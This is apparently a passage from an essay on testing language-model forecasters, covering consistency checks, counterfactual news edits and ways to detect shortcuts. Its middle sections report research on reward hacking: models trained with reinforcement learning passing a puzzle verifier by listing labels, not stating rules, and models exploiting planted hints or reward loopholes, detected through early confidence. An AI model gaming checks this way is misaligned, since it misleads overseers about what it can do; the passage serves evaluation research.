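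Chandak and colleagues included this control by running all ten consistency checks on both OpenForecaster-8B and the original Qwen3-8B. The questions covered events up to 2028, and the models answered without news articles. The table also shows whether a forecaster who always says 10% would pass each check.

| What the check requires | Would always saying 10% pass? | Change in violation after training |
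|---|---|---|
| "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone | Yes | −75% |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | Yes | −67% |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | Yes | −33% |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | Yes | −25% |
| A forecast equals the weighted average of the forecasts if B happens and if it doesn't | Yes | −18% |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either alone | Yes | −12% |
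| "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | No | −31% |
| A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | No | −15% |
| The same rule with three events | No | −3% |
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | No | +46% |

*Violations are average guaranteed profits, so a negative change is an improvement. The rules are simplified.*

Overall, violations fell by 15%, or by 4% on a second measure based on sampling error. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, which don't match its table.) Training made the model more consistent on most checks, as one would expect if it had acquired a more coherent picture of the world. But the model improved on every check that a constant forecaster passes and got worse on negation, the check that such a forecaster fails most clearly. Moving many answers towards the same low number would produce much of this pattern, though not the improvement on two other checks that a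 constant forecaster fails.

The deterioration on negation is also smaller than the 46% increase suggests. The average violation rose from 0.043 to 0.063. A model would produce those violations if it gave about 40% to both an event and its negation before training, and about 38% to both afterwards. It would produce the same violations if it gave both about 60% before and 62% afterwards, and the published figures don't show whether the two probabilities added up to more or less than 100%. Reporting their average sum, as *OptimismBench* in effect does, would show whether training had taught the model to lean towards "No".

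### Coherent answers from a forecaster who knows nothing special

A forecaster can be coherent without being accurate. In an extreme example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and never contradicts itself.

The researchers tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each model saw 60 days of returns and answered 14 questions about the next day, built from four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a smaller rise and a larger rise. The researchers then calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee for each unit staked. This profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation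 of 0.91, so coherence helped to identify the better forecasters, but it made small differences in accuracy look much larger.

Suppose a forecaster ignores the individual stock and assumes a bell curve, with probabilities of 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% for the four ranges. Its 14 answers would be perfectly consistent because they all come from the same four numbers. If returns did follow the curve, its expected Brier score would be about 0.205, in the middle of the range for the language models. A forecaster using a good prior would therefore get a perfect score on the coherence test with very little loss of accuracy.

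The test may even favour models that rely on priors over models that use evidence. Showing GPT-OSS-120B how often the stock's past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent. Giving it the company's name and a news headline made them much less coherent. So did telling it to start from the past frequencies and then apply judgement, which is close to the advice human forecasters get. The model answered each question in a separate session, so it could interpret the same headline differently each time, a problem that a model would avoid by ignoring the headline.

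### Changing the news instead of the question

In the ceasefire example, reversing a key fact is the only edit that distinguishes the model that reasons from the one that matches wording. It also comes closer to testing reasoning than removing the articles does, because the model still has to work out what they imply. Lee and colleagues proposed fictional news for training, and similar articles could be used as a test.

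But a model can pass such a test by believing everything it reads. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that a single false report reversed 74–82% of the forecasts that had opposed it, on every leading model tested. Current models clearly respond to the information they are given, but responding by the right amount is harder.

*OptimismBench* tests whether a model's forecast rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the evidence for an outcome gets stronger. Five models failed this test in 27–47% of cases, although they rarely made the simpler mistake of rating two events together as likelier than one of them alone (0–10%). Passing logical checks like the second one is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge how strongly news supports an outcome.

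Testers could make several edited versions of the same set of articles. One would reverse the key fact, another would strengthen it, and a third would change something that shouldn't matter, such as the reporter's name. The third would identify models that react to any change. This is a risk, since Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

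If nine articles describe deadlocked talks and a tenth is edited to announce a signing date, a sceptical reader could justifiably leave their forecast almost unchanged. Testing whether a model's forecast depends on the signing date, rather than on how credible the source seems, requires rewriting all ten articles so that they agree.

### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

Altered problems have already exposed shortcuts in models trained with reinforcement learning, though in logic rather than forecasting. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a model can also just list each train's direction, such as train 0 going east and train 1 going west. A program that checks only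 whether each train gets the right label accepts both answers.

The researchers therefore checked each answer again after renaming the trains and cars. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old train names. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low / medium / high effort | 0 / 32 / 83 |
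| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B (longer reinforcement learning) | 13 |
| Eight models without this kind of training | 0 |

Helff and colleagues had to infer how OpenAI trained its models, and reinforcement learning didn't produce the shortcut in OLMo-3, so their training experiment is better evidence of what causes the shortcut. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one for passing the original check and the other for passing the renamed one. About halfway through, the first copy began to score higher on the original check than on the renamed one. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10, while the second copy's gap stayed near zero.

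Renaming is hard to apply to forecasting questions. In the puzzles, names are irrelevant by design, so an answer that depends on them must be wrong. Replacing Russia and Ukraine with invented countries would remove information about the war, so a good forecaster's answer should change. Altering details such as the order of the articles shouldn't change a good forecast, but few shortcuts are likely to depend on them.

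The training result transfers better. A team could reward a model on both a question and its negation, so that half of the answers are "Yes". A model that always said 10% would then have an average Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. This would remove the reward for always favoring "No", but it wouldn't penalize the model that matches wording, because that model handles negations correctly. To penalize it, the altered versions would have to include different news, with outcomes to match.

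### When the model makes up its mind

Reading a model's reasoning seems a more direct way to learn how it reached a forecast. Chandak and colleagues publish some of OpenForecaster's summaries of its own reasoning at different stages of training. One question was who would give Harvard a week to produce records about its exchange visitors. Before training, the model named Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with 95% confidence, because the articles described her earlier demands. Later in training, it identified the question as being about the Secretary of State and correctly named Marco Rubio, with 70% confidence.

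This is probably partly better reasoning, but the decisive clue came from the question's background text, which a language model had written from an article that gave the answer. The summary is also wrong that Rubio was already Secretary of State in 2024. Even with the reasoning visible, it's hard to tell whether the model had learned to read carefully or to look for clues that question writers leave.

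In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each step, forced the model to answer, and measured how concentrated its next-word probabilities were on a few options. This method doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. A model that works through a problem should become more certain as it goes, while one that has taken a shortcut may be certain almost from the start and use the remaining steps to justify its answer.

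The researchers deliberately built the shortcuts into mathematics and programming problems. Some prompts included a claim that a Stanford professor believed in a particular answer. In some other mathematics problems, the answer was the question's index number. In others, the reward program accepted any number divisible by 5 as well as the correct answer. An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed only when the hint or loophole was present.

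The score was the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut answer would show more early certainty than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 50%. Across three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, the score was 78–95% in mathematics but only 64–77% in programming. GPT-4o read the written reasoning and was generally worse at spotting the shortcuts.

Early certainty would be a poor sign of cheating in forecasting. A forecaster who takes the outside view should have an estimate before reading the news, and on many questions the news gives no reason to change it. Later changes don't always improve the forecast either, as in the WorldAtlas example.

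Cutting off the reasoning on two matched versions of a question might transfer to forecasting. A reasoner could start at 5% with both the original ceasefire articles and the rewritten ones, then give different forecasts after reaching the article about the signing date. A prior-matcher would discuss that article and stay at 5%. Zhang and colleagues tested nothing like this, and forecasts would need a different measure, since a model can be very sure that its answer is "5%".

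### What a pass or a failure would mean

| Test | What a failure would suggest | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Question and negation | A lean towards one answer, possibly older than the training | Always saying 50%, or knowing the frequencies |
| Later deadline | Forecasts that don't track time properly | Any constant forecast |
| Conditional probabilities | Answers that don't come from one consistent picture | Knowing the frequencies, or being certain of a wrong outcome |
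| Reversed key fact | Ignoring the fact, or distrusting the article | Believing every headline |
| Changed irrelevant detail | Reacting to surface features | Ignoring all the articles |
| Early commitment | Little by itself, because a prior is legitimate | A prior-matcher whose estimate drifts as it writes |

The reversed-fact and irrelevant-detail tests are most useful together, because a model that ignores the news fails the first and one that reacts to everything fails the second. If a model did better on both after outcome training, the improvement would be hard to attribute to a better prior. Checking whether its forecasts moved by the right amount would still require real outcomes.
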